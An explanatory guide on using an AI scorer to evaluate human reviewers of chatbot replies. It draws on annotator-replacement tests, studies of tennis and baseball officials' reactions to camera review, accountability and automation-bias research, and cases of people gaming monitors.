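Before a company lets an AI score reviewers, it should check that the AI can do their job at least about as well as they can. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people independently label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets one of them aside, say Ana, and compares her labels and the AI's with the others' labels. It calculates the share of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the AI does.

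Because human work costs more, the test subtracts an allowance from Ana's share. The AI wins against her if its share is significantly higher than what remains. The test repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The researchers set the allowance at 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, whose labels cost more. Suppose Ana does at least as well as the AI on 85 of 100 replies, and the AI does at least as well as Ana on 80. The AI is 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 6, so it wins with the expert allowance but not with the crowdworker one. An AI can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it will score, so a company setting a standard for experts should choose a smaller allowance.

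Results varied by task and even within a task. On two of the ten datasets, no model passed with basic prompts. On images of skin lesions, all the tested models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. The company should therefore run the test separately for prices, medical advice and tone.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for pools in which different people label different items. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether chance-corrected agreement falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt and in 47.3% with the best prompt for each. On an image dataset with known answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as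 accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because an AI that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

The original test can fail when violations are rare. If an AI that never flags anything were tested against the reviewers who flag 100 of 1,000 replies, it would match the majority often enough to pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for such unbalanced labels. The test by Omar and colleagues would reject this AI, because adding its labels would cut chance-corrected agreement from about 0.29 to 0.12. The company should still add extra violations to the test, as with the reference set.

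Neither test can show that the AI is right where most people are wrong, because both use what human annotators have in common as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal AI under their test gives the majority's answer. An AI that scored overseers this way would still mark down the only reviewer who recognises a disguised dosage suggestion. As with other evaluation data, the people who label the test items shouldn't see the AI's labels beforehand or be scored by the AI.

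An AI that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more reviewer, so when it disagrees with a reviewer, the company should look at the case again, as it would if a colleague had disagreed. The company can send the expert panel a random sample of both disagreements and agreements, with the source of each verdict hidden, and base scores on the panel's decisions.

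## Decide what happens when the AI contradicts a finished judgment

A panel can't examine every disagreement, so the company lets the scorer replace a reviewer's verdict when the scorer's confidence is high. Each replacement may fix a mistake. But reviewers who know the scorer can overrule them may judge differently, even on replies where it doesn't.

Sport is the clearest test of this, because officials make their calls without seeing the machine's reading, and cameras measure even the calls that nobody disputes. Reversals happen immediately and in public, which makes it easier to see how officials react. However, the cameras are almost never wrong, and a scorer of chatbot replies often is.

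### Tennis before and after camera review

In 2006, top tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. The Hawk-Eye system uses six to ten cameras to work out where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. Its reading overrules the official's call. Some tournaments had run the cameras for broadcasts before players could challenge, so the same measurements exist for matches with and without review.

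Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches without review and 589 with it, all from 2005 to 2008. These matches contained 474,097 bounces, of which 3.55% landed within 100 mm of a line and 0.7% within 20 mm. The cameras recorded where balls landed but not what officials called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. Records of players' challenges showed the original call when review had reversed it. Video of 43 matches showed that the researchers' method had linked 136 of 144 challenges to the right point.

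The analysis compared balls that landed at similar distances from the line, and adjusted for ball speed, the score, the round and the level of the tournament.

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change in mistake rate with review | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | +8.6 points | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm inside | Calling it out | −4.1 points | −11.4 to +4.0 |
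| 20 to 40 mm inside | Calling it out | −7.7 points | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without review, officials had wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed just outside the line, so an increase of 8.6 points is large. The first two estimates are uncertain on their own, but the evidence is stronger for the gap between the two sides of the line. The change just outside exceeded the average change in the two inside bands by 14.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9. This gap means that officials had started calling balls "in" on less evidence.

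The shift seems to have built up gradually. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the share that officials called "in" was falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review and rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards. A company that tests for such a change only in the first few weeks could miss most of it.

This comparison is observational. Nearly all the tournaments without review came before those with it, and the data don't identify individual officials. When the researchers used only events observed both with and without review, the gap fell from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant in this smaller sample (p = 0.152). Leaving out any single event gave estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no one tournament explains the result. The data therefore establish the direction of the shift better than its size.

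A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in, and that their training and assessment had not changed. The tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess officials in those years, so they changed their calls even though no score or pay depended on it.

### Why officials came to prefer one mistake

Wrongly calling a ball in is an easier mistake to correct than wrongly calling it out. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call, the ball was out and the point is over. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and nobody can restart it. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, in front of two players and a crowd who may disagree.

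Officials also changed their calls after a reversal in the same match. They called fewer close balls in after review changed an "in" call to "out", and more in after the opposite reversal. In one version of the analysis, each reversed "out" call shifted later calls by 8.9 points more than each reversed "in" call did.

Players choose which calls to challenge, so something else about those moments might explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared reversals with challenges that upheld the official's call. A reversed "out" call came with an extra 11.5-point shift towards calling balls in, and a reversed "in" call came with an extra 6.7-point shift towards calling them out. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that officials reacted to being reversed, but weaker evidence that they reacted more strongly to the more awkward reversals,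 those of "out" calls.

There is little sign that officials took less care because the cameras would catch their mistakes. After adjustment, their mistake rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, however, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) suggests that officials were already watching serves as closely as they could, so review could change whether they tended to call close serves in or out, but not how well they saw the ball.

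The researchers have become more cautious about the cause. The 2024 article emphasises the shame of a public reversal and the wish to avoid the awkward remedy. In a February 2025 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues built a model in which officials weigh the effort of paying attention against how much they dislike being overruled. They estimated that review made officials care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. In the November 2026 version, they say the data can't separate embarrassment from other explanations, such as learning from the reversals or adapting to which mistakes players challenge.

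The cause of the shift affects how to design a review system. If embarrassment caused it, private corrections should reduce it. If officials were avoiding having to decide whether to replay the point, private corrections wouldn't help, but giving that decision to someone else might.

### What review is worth once people react

One way to forecast the value of corrections is to count how many of last year's mistakes the machine would have fixed. This assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes. Almog and colleagues compared such a forecast with what happened on balls within 100 mm of the line.

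| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrongly "in" | Wrongly "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Forecast of mistakes left after corrections | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Officials' mistakes with review, before corrections | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Review corrected only 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls, because players did not challenge every mistake. Applying those rates to the mistakes officials made before review predicts 3.7 fewer mistakes per 100 calls. Mistakes actually fell by 4.9 per 100 calls, because officials also made fewer to begin with. If every mistake does the same harm and corrections have no downside, review is worth about 32% more than the prediction suggests.

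The general calculation needs three quantities for each kind of mistake: the harm *w* done by one that nobody corrects, the share *η* that review corrects, and the cost *k* of putting a corrected one right. The expected cost of each initial mistake is then:

ℓ = (1 − η)w + ηk

The value of review differs from the forecast by the sum of (E₀ − E₁)ℓ over both kinds of mistake, where E₀ is the rate of a mistake without review and E₁ is its initial rate with review. A kind of mistake that becomes rarer with review raises the value above the forecast, and one that becomes more common lowers it.

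In tennis, about 0.4 more wrong "in" calls and 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls remained per 100 calls than the forecast predicted. The forecast overstates the value of review if a wrong "in" call does more than roughly four times the harm of a wrong "out" call. The researchers give the example of a system that costs $50,000 per court per week, or $80 for each of an assumed 625 close calls. If a wrong "out" call costs $400 and a wrong "in" call costs $4,000, the forecast saving is about $83 a call, so the system seems worth buying. Including the officials' reaction lowers the saving to about $74 a call, which is less than the system costs.

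These calculations use unadjusted mistake rates. The overall fall in officials' mistakes could be due to chance, so the 32% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate of what review adds.

The same thing could happen in the reviewer pool. Suppose that, per 1,000 replies, reviewers miss 10 violations and wrongly flag 60 clean replies. If the scorer corrects half of each and makes no mistakes of its own, the company expects 5 missed violations and 30 false flags to remain. But suppose reviewers dislike having their flags overturned and become reluctant to flag, so they now miss 20 violations and wrongly flag 20 clean replies. After corrections, 10 missed violations and 10 false flags remain.

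The total is 20 errors instead of the expected 35, but as many violations reach customers as before the company introduced corrections. If a missed violation does more than four times the harm of a false flag, the result is worse than the forecast. To notice this, the company has to keep both the reviewer's original verdict and the corrected one, because the final records would show only that errors had fallen.

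### Baseball and the umpire's boundary

Major League Baseball, North America's top league, introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call. The stadium screen then shows where the pitch went, and the machine's call is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

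Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from 2026. For pitches near one edge of the zone, their basic model is:

probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here *d* is the pitch's distance inside the edge in inches, and is negative if the pitch was outside. *Boundary position*, α, is the distance outside the edge at which the umpire is equally likely to call a strike or a ball. *Boundary sharpness* depends on σ, the width of the band in which calls change from mostly balls to mostly strikes, so a smaller σ means a sharper boundary. Position roughly corresponds to criterion, and sharpness to sensitivity.

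These invented values show why the two need separate measurements.

| Umpire's boundary | Pitch one inch outside: wrongly called a strike | Pitch one inch inside: wrongly called a ball |
|---|---|---|
| One inch too wide (α = 1, σ = 1) | 50% | 12% |
| In the right place (α = 0, σ = 1) | 27% | 27% |
| In the right place and sharper (α = 0, σ = 0.5) | 12% | 12% |

Moving the boundary inward reduces one mistake and increases the other. Only a sharper boundary reduces both.

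Umpires' calls had been changing for years before 2026, so Lee and colleagues extended the trend from the previous 11 seasons by one year and compared 2026 with that forecast. Umpires' boundary was further in than predicted for the zone as a whole and for three of its four edges, which brought it closer to the machine's zone. Sharpness, or how precisely umpires applied their boundary, stayed close to its existing trend, with no detectable improvement from review.

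For example, mistakes on the changeup, a slow pitch that batters can take for a fast one, moved from one side to the other. The researchers compared calls near the boundary with the 2026 zone.

| Changeups near the boundary | 2015–2025 average | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pitches called strikes | 40.8% | 20.2% |
| Inside pitches called balls | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| All wrong calls | 26.9% | 19.2% |

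The overall figure improved by more than a quarter, but pitchers lost more strikes they had earned. Changeups were an extreme case. For all six pitch types in the study, umpires called strikes on far fewer pitches outside the strike zone, but wrongly called balls rose significantly only for changeups.

Some apparent favouritism also shrank. Before 2026, umpires generally called a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for leading players, than for other batters. That gap narrowed in 2026, but umpires still called a much wider zone at three balls and no strikes than at no balls and two strikes. A company could similarly check whether corrections make reviewers more consistent between, say, polite and angry customers.

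### Reversals left no detectable lasting lesson

Lee and colleagues also examined what umpires called after an individual reversal, looking at pitches at the same edge of the zone in the same game. They compared these calls with those that followed a challenge that had upheld the umpire's call.

When review showed that an umpire had wrongly called a pitch a ball, the umpire's boundary at that edge of the strike zone moved outward for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After a wrongly called strike, it tended to move inward, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.145). The other three edges showed no clear change, and sharpness did not change consistently.

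Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game. The estimates don't rule out a small lasting effect, but they give the company little reason to rely on a notice that the scorer changed a verdict to train reviewers. After such a notice, reviewers may be more careful about medical advice for the rest of the afternoon, then judge it the next day as they did before the notice.

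### The definition of a strike changed too

Baseball introduced challenges and a new strike zone for judging them in the same season. The zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, stretching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Umpires may have moved their boundary because players could challenge them, because the definition of a strike had changed, or for both reasons. All umpires started under the new system at once, so there is no comparison group for telling these explanations apart. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same fixed zone and adjusted for differences between the official zones. This makes the seasons comparable, but it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

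A new definition can also change a score even when behaviour stays the same. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, calls the challenge system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The site's grades had previously allowed for some uncertainty about a pitch's location. It estimated from past data that removing this allowance would count 1.5 more of every 100 calls as wrong.

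A company that rewrites its definition of medical advice and starts corrections in the same week will face the same problem. It should introduce the new definition first, let reviewers use it for a few weeks, and then start corrections for some teams before others.

### Which mistakes come to light

Players decide which calls the machine reviews. They won 54% of their challenges over the full 2026 season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, Associated Press). That figure is a poor measure of umpires' accuracy, because players challenge calls they already think are wrong.

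Players also leave many wrong calls unchallenged. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team had a challenge left, batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of the time, and the pitcher's side 31% to 65%. Players can't see the exact measurements, and their challenges followed the information they had more closely than the pitch's true position. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference.

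How sure a player needs to be before challenging a call also depends on how many runs a reversal would be worth. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* explains that if a reversal would be worth 0.3 runs, the player needs to be only 40% sure of winning. This follows if a lost challenge reduces the team's expected runs by about 0.2, because a 40% chance of gaining 0.3 then balances a 60% chance of losing 0.2. On the same assumption, the player would need to be 80% sure if a reversal would be worth 0.05 runs.

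Players don't always follow that logic. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes two calls in the first inning with two outs and both challenges available. One batter didn't challenge a called strike on a pitch that had missed the zone, which ended the inning and left two teammates on base. In another game, a batter successfully challenged the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base and much less to gain.

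The people who can challenge also differ in skill. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers 4,452 challenges from part of the season.

| Who challenged | Challenges | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% |

Catchers and pitchers challenge when they think the umpire missed a strike, and batters when they think the umpire wrongly called one. In these figures, challenges reversed 1,395 missed strikes and 978 wrongly called strikes. An umpire who learned only from reversals would have had more reason to call extra strikes, yet umpires' boundaries had shifted towards calling fewer. The new definition of the zone may explain this better than the reversals do. However, the counts come from after that shift, so the threat of challenges from batters may still have contributed.

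Tennis officials also faced uneven pressure. Players' challenges corrected about a third of wrong "in" calls but only about a fifth of wrong "out" calls, so officials shifted towards making wrong "in" calls.

### Decide who can trigger a correction

In the reviewer pool, who can ask for a second look affects how often reviewers flag replies. If the team that runs the chatbot can contest flags but nobody contests passes, reviewers will hear only about the flags they got wrong, and the easiest way to avoid those complaints is to flag less. Customers create the opposite pressure if they complain about bad replies that reviewers passed.

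The scorer also corrects selectively. If it usually has high confidence about prices but rarely about tone, reviewers will learn a lot about prices and almost nothing about tone. One-sided corrections could also affect other professions. Kellogg Insight describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm can overturn a bail judge's decisions to release defendants. Almog suggests that the threat of reversal might lead the judge to release fewer people.

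The expert panel's random sample of passes and flags can counter this, because it shows how many mistakes of each kind reviewers make and what share of them the corrections catch. If corrections catch 60% of false flags but only 10% of missed violations, reviewers get a misleading picture of where they go wrong. Sharing the sample's results with reviewers would show them both kinds of mistake in their true proportions.

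### Decide when the AI's verdict should stand

Tennis and baseball can use the machine's call as the final decision because it is almost always right. The scorer in the earlier example was right 85% of the time, but when it and the reviewer disagreed, the reviewer was right in about 61% of cases. Always using the scorer's verdict in disagreements would therefore make the final verdicts worse. The scorer may be right more often in disagreements where its confidence is high, but the company has to check this against the reference set.

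If, as before, one missed violation is as harmful as four false flags, overturning a flag makes sense only when the scorer is right in more than 80% of the cases where it disagrees with a flag. For overturning a pass, the threshold is only 20%.

But at 20%, four out of five of those reviewers were right to pass the reply, so a notice saying that the scorer had corrected them would mislead most of them. The company can block a reply as a precaution without recording the reviewer's verdict as a mistake. Only a panel decision, or a verdict from a scorer that has proved nearly perfect on that rule, should count as evidence that the reviewer was wrong.

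Reviewers also need a way to contest corrections. A tennis official has little reason to dispute a camera accurate to a few millimetres, but a reviewer may know that the scorer has misread a disclaimer. To keep the number of appeals manageable, the company could adapt baseball's two-challenge rule, giving each reviewer a few appeals a week and letting them keep any that succeed. It would still need the random sample to measure how often the scorer is wrong, because reviewers with limited appeals would mostly contest the scorer's mistakes they feel sure about.

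### Decide who hears about a reversal and who clears up after it

The sports evidence doesn't establish how much publicity matters, because tennis reversals became immediate, public and binding at the same time. Almog and colleagues note that public scrutiny may also discourage people from relying on review as a safety net. A company that keeps corrections private might therefore spare reviewers embarrassment but lead some of them to take less care.

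It can test this by randomly assigning reviewers to hear about each correction at once or to receive a private weekly summary. Posting individual corrections where colleagues can see them seems hard to justify when the scorer is often wrong. Notices should also tell reviewers when the panel upheld their verdict against the scorer's. Otherwise, reviewers will hear about the scorer only when the panel sided with it, and may come to trust it more than they should.

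The company should plan the work that follows a reversal as carefully as the reversal itself. A reviewer whose flag the scorer overturns might have to write an explanation and apologise to the customer for the delay, while one who misses a violation does nothing because another team handles it. Flagging then carries a risk of extra work that passing doesn't, much as calling a ball out did for tennis officials. The company should give the follow-up to the same people in both cases, or at least make it equally burdensome for the reviewer.

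For rules where violations do serious harm, the scorer should finish checking the verdict before the reply goes out. If it checks verdicts overnight instead, the company can still release a wrongly blocked reply late, but it can't take back medical advice that was wrongly passed. It would have to contact the customer, who may already have acted on the advice.

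## Decide what depends on the score

The company can use reviewers' scores to choose which rules to go over with each of them, or to decide who gets a bonus and who keeps their job. It can also choose how much to tell reviewers about how the scorer judges. These choices affect whether reviewers work harder at being right or only at scoring well.

### Who reviewers think they answer to

People are accountable when they expect to justify their judgments to someone. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and found that people think harder when they don't know their audience's view, but drift towards that view when they do. The effect also depends on what people are accountable for, and those who must answer for their accuracy tend to examine information more carefully. If these findings apply to the reviewer pool, reviewers should behave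 differently under different kinds of score.

| What the company does | What reviewers can aim for | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the scorer's verdicts and rewards agreement with them | The scorer's verdict | Conformity, even where the scorer is wrong |
| Hides the scorer's verdicts but rewards agreement with them | A guess at the scorer's verdict | Closer reading, unless reviewers think they can guess |
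| Hides the scorer's verdicts and rewards agreement with the expert panel | The right answer | More checking, including of replies the assistant passed |

These are predictions, because the research concerned human audiences. Telling people that they are accountable may also change little. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which they could make automation errors, and making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

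At work, people also answer to particular colleagues. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising-agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advert. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations among the known downsides of accountability, so this risk also applies to people whose job is to evaluate.

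### Reviewers will guess what a hidden scorer rewards

Reviewers who can't see the scorer's verdicts can still guess what it scores highly, because people have theories about AI. Across 12 studies with 13,342 people, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical than those who expected a person (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They probably believed an AI would value analysis more. In another study, people with no assessor gave an average analytical rating of 5.42. Expecting a human assessor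 raised it to 5.60, and expecting an AI raised it to 5.85.

The effect was smaller but persisted when 1,789 people ranked their own traits to win a place in a real research pool. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision after an AI screening weakened the effect but did not remove it. It disappeared when people first wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. A company that promises a human will always have the last word should therefore expect less protection from that promise than from correcting false beliefs about the scorer.

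Those studies measured how people described themselves. Reviewers might also judge differently, but this is conjecture. For example, they might check a patronising reply for forbidden phrases instead of asking how the customer would feel about it.

*When an AI Judges Your Work* measured the work itself in a captioning experiment. The 208 participants each described 20 images and earned $1 whenever a caption ranked in the top 30% for its image. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human grader (251 characters against 229), took less time (85 seconds against 94), and pasted text into more of their captions (20.1% against 10.4%). Among captions of the same length, those from the group expecting ChatGPT earned grades 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, whether ChatGPT or people did the grading.

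The quality result is less secure than it looks because the choice of grader changed how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length no longer compares randomly formed groups. Most of the pasting came from 26 people who pasted in nearly every round, so the doubling depends on relatively few participants. If the company uses an AI to grade the reasons reviewers write for their verdicts, it should still watch for longer reasons and for reasons that another AI wrote.

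### When a manager can see who follows the AI

A company worried about automation bias might report to managers how often each reviewer accepts the assistant's suggestions. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this kind of reporting on 450 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labour market. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each choice, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch their answer if the AI's was different.

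The job paid $10, and a human-resources specialist's ratings influenced who could return for $20. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of the workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
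|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Making workers' switching visible led them to follow the AI less, but it did not make them better at telling good suggestions from bad. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers, which were no more accurate. When Almog took the other group's results and cancelled 14% of their switches at random, their gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

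Almog's model shows why someone might reject advice they expect to be right. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer, κ the AI's chance of being right, and λ the penalty the worker expects for each switch, counted in correct answers. The worker should switch only if:

p < κ − λ

Almog later had returning workers rate one another and based part of their pay on how accurately a colleague they had rated went on to perform. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a colleague's rating by about one point, and an extra percentage point of switching to the AI's answer lowered it by 0.36. To get the best rating, a worker who expects that penalty and faces an AI that is right 85% of the time should switch only when less than 49% sure of their own answer. A worker who is 70% sure would keep their answer, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

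Reassuring the workers did not help. Half of those whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist knew of their strong record on the platform, and they behaved like the other half. Some said this had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. People also followed the AI less in a companion experiment where the observer's opinion had no effect on their pay, so this behavior can occur without a financial incentive.

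In this task the AI was more accurate than any worker working alone, so following it less was bound to lower accuracy. On tone, where the assistant may be worse than the reviewers, following it less could raise accuracy. But the company can't count on reviewers to know which suggestions to reject. Managers should see how often a reviewer was right when disagreeing with the assistant, but not how often the reviewer accepted its suggestions.

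### Blame for contradicting an AI

After a mistake has done harm, overseers can face the opposite pressure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

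When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient's side from a half to a third. In a follow-up that Bernstein discussed with AJMC (2026), mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, than on one who had read it twice.

Agreement with an AI can also make an unusual decision seem more reasonable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy. American laypeople rated the doctor's reasonableness at 5.16 out of 7 when the doctor gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice, and at 4.74 when the doctor gave a nonstandard dose against it. German physicians, whose profession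 supplies the experts that German courts rely on, drew a similar distinction, but German laypeople did not.

These experiments show how outsiders assign blame, but not that doctors change their decisions to avoid it. Evidence on real decision-makers comes from bail courts. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Albright in which a recommendation to be lenient changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. That would make sense if a recommendation protects a judge's reputation when a released defendant reoffends, but the study doesn't prove this was the motive.

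Suppose a company penalizes a reviewer four times as heavily for a missed violation as for a false flag. The reviewer should then flag any reply that seems at least 20% likely to break a rule. If the company penalizes a miss six times as heavily as a false flag when its records show that the assistant flagged the reply, the threshold for those replies falls to about 14%. Reviewers would agree with more of the assistant's flags without having seen anything new in the replies. They would have no similar reason to look harder at replies the assistant passed, because a mistake the assistant also made is easier to excuse. Apparent automation bias could therefore be a sensible response to how the company assigns blame.

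When the company investigates a missed violation, it should tell the investigator how often the assistant's flags and passes are wrong for that rule. It may also help if the reviewer recorded a verdict before seeing the assistant's, because that shows the reviewer examined the reply independently.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Drivers of partly automated cars are overseers too, since they have to watch a system that steers and brakes, and take over when it fails. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3. At the time, the car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If the driver applied none, the car showed a silent visual warning, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the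 trip.

| Warnings per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning only | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before warnings escalated and the consequences became unpleasant, so their attention seemed to improve if judged by escalated warnings alone. But they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and the share of time they had no hands on the wheel around first warnings rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers ended 126 of the 3,858 warnings by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, which the sensor mistook for a hand. The sensor also failed to detect a hand that was already on the wheel in about half of the first-warning cases with usable video.

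The study had no comparison group without warnings, so growing trust in Autopilot could explain part of the inattention. One driver also caused 12 of the 16 shutdowns. But the drivers' behaviour is consistent with people learning exactly what a monitor requires and how late they can supply it. The sensor applied a fixed rule, much simpler than an AI scorer, so reviewers might take longer to learn what the scorer requires.

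The company would invite the same response if it measured care by how long a reviewer keeps each reply open. Reviewers could meet a 30-second minimum by opening several replies at once, and someone who reads quickly and well would have to wait. The company can use these times to help choose whose work to examine, but it shouldn't count them towards the score.

### Dismissal on secret evidence

Contractors who help train OpenAI's models can be fired for using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three of them. Some contractors rate ChatGPT's answers, much as the reviewer pool does, and others check the raters' work. The case involves people policing AI use rather than AI scoring people, but it is relevant here because the stakes are high and the people under suspicion don't know how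 the checkers identify AI use.

One document bars the checkers from using AI or using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The document also forbids them to tell raters why they suspect AI, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI to complete a task.

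The reporting documents the rules and the dismissals, but not how many accusations were wrong or whether keeping the signs secret reduced AI use. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs for it all the time, so the threat of dismissal evidently hadn't stopped them. Another, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Looking for AI-style writing wouldn't catch this contractor, who gave the bad ratings without using AI.

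### How much to tell reviewers

Keeping the signs of AI use secret makes sense, because a rater who learns that checkers look for certain punctuation can change the punctuation and keep using AI. But raters who never learn why their work looked wrong can't improve it, and a rater wrongly accused of using AI can't answer the charge. Similarly, if a reviewer's score from a hidden scorer falls from 88% to 81% without explanation, the reviewer knows only that they should do something differently.

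The company can avoid much of this conflict by explaining the standard fully while keeping the details of its checks secret. Reviewers should know that a dosage suggestion phrased as a question counts as medical advice, and should see the panel's reasons for difficult examples. They don't need to know which replies the panel will sample next month, or which features the scorer treats as warning signs. Once the company no longer needs a reply for testing, it can show it to reviewers with the panel's explanation. It can't use that reply as a test again, but reviewers can learn from the right answer instead of from patterns in the scores.

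A trial can show whether the explanations help. The company randomly assigns some reviewers to receive only their score, and others to receive the panel's reasons for the verdicts they got wrong. The panel then judges a new sample of both groups' work. If the second group is right more often, including on replies where the scorer is wrong, its members have probably learned the rules better. If they only agree with the scorer more often, the feedback has taught them to conform.

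Secrecy is harder to defend when a reviewer may lose their job. The company can still keep its warning signs private if it uses them only to decide whose work to investigate. A dismissal should depend on specific verdicts that the reviewer can see and contest, and someone who didn't make the accusation should decide it.

### Coaching or pay

Nobody has yet shown directly, for people who oversee AI, whether a score does less harm when it is used for coaching than when it determines pay. One reason to prefer coaching is that scores can reward imitation. In the earlier example, a reviewer who predicted the scorer's verdicts scored 95%, while an honest reviewer scored 78%, so a bonus based on that score would pay reviewers to imitate the scorer. They gain less from imitation when the score only starts a conversation about particular replies, and the imitation is easier to notice because they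 have to explain their verdicts.

People will still adapt to a score even if no money depends on it. Tennis officials changed their calls although their pay didn't depend on the cameras. Offering money doesn't reliably make people more careful either. In *Bias in the Loop*, a prize made no meaningful difference.

Monthly scores are also too noisy to divide a bonus fairly. Suppose the panel checks 100 replies from each of two reviewers, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other 87%. In about one month in four, the weaker reviewer will come out ahead by luck. Over a year, with 1,200 replies each, the chance falls to about 1%. Pay should therefore depend on the annual figure, but coaching can use the monthly sample, because discussing a rule with the wrong person wastes only an hour.

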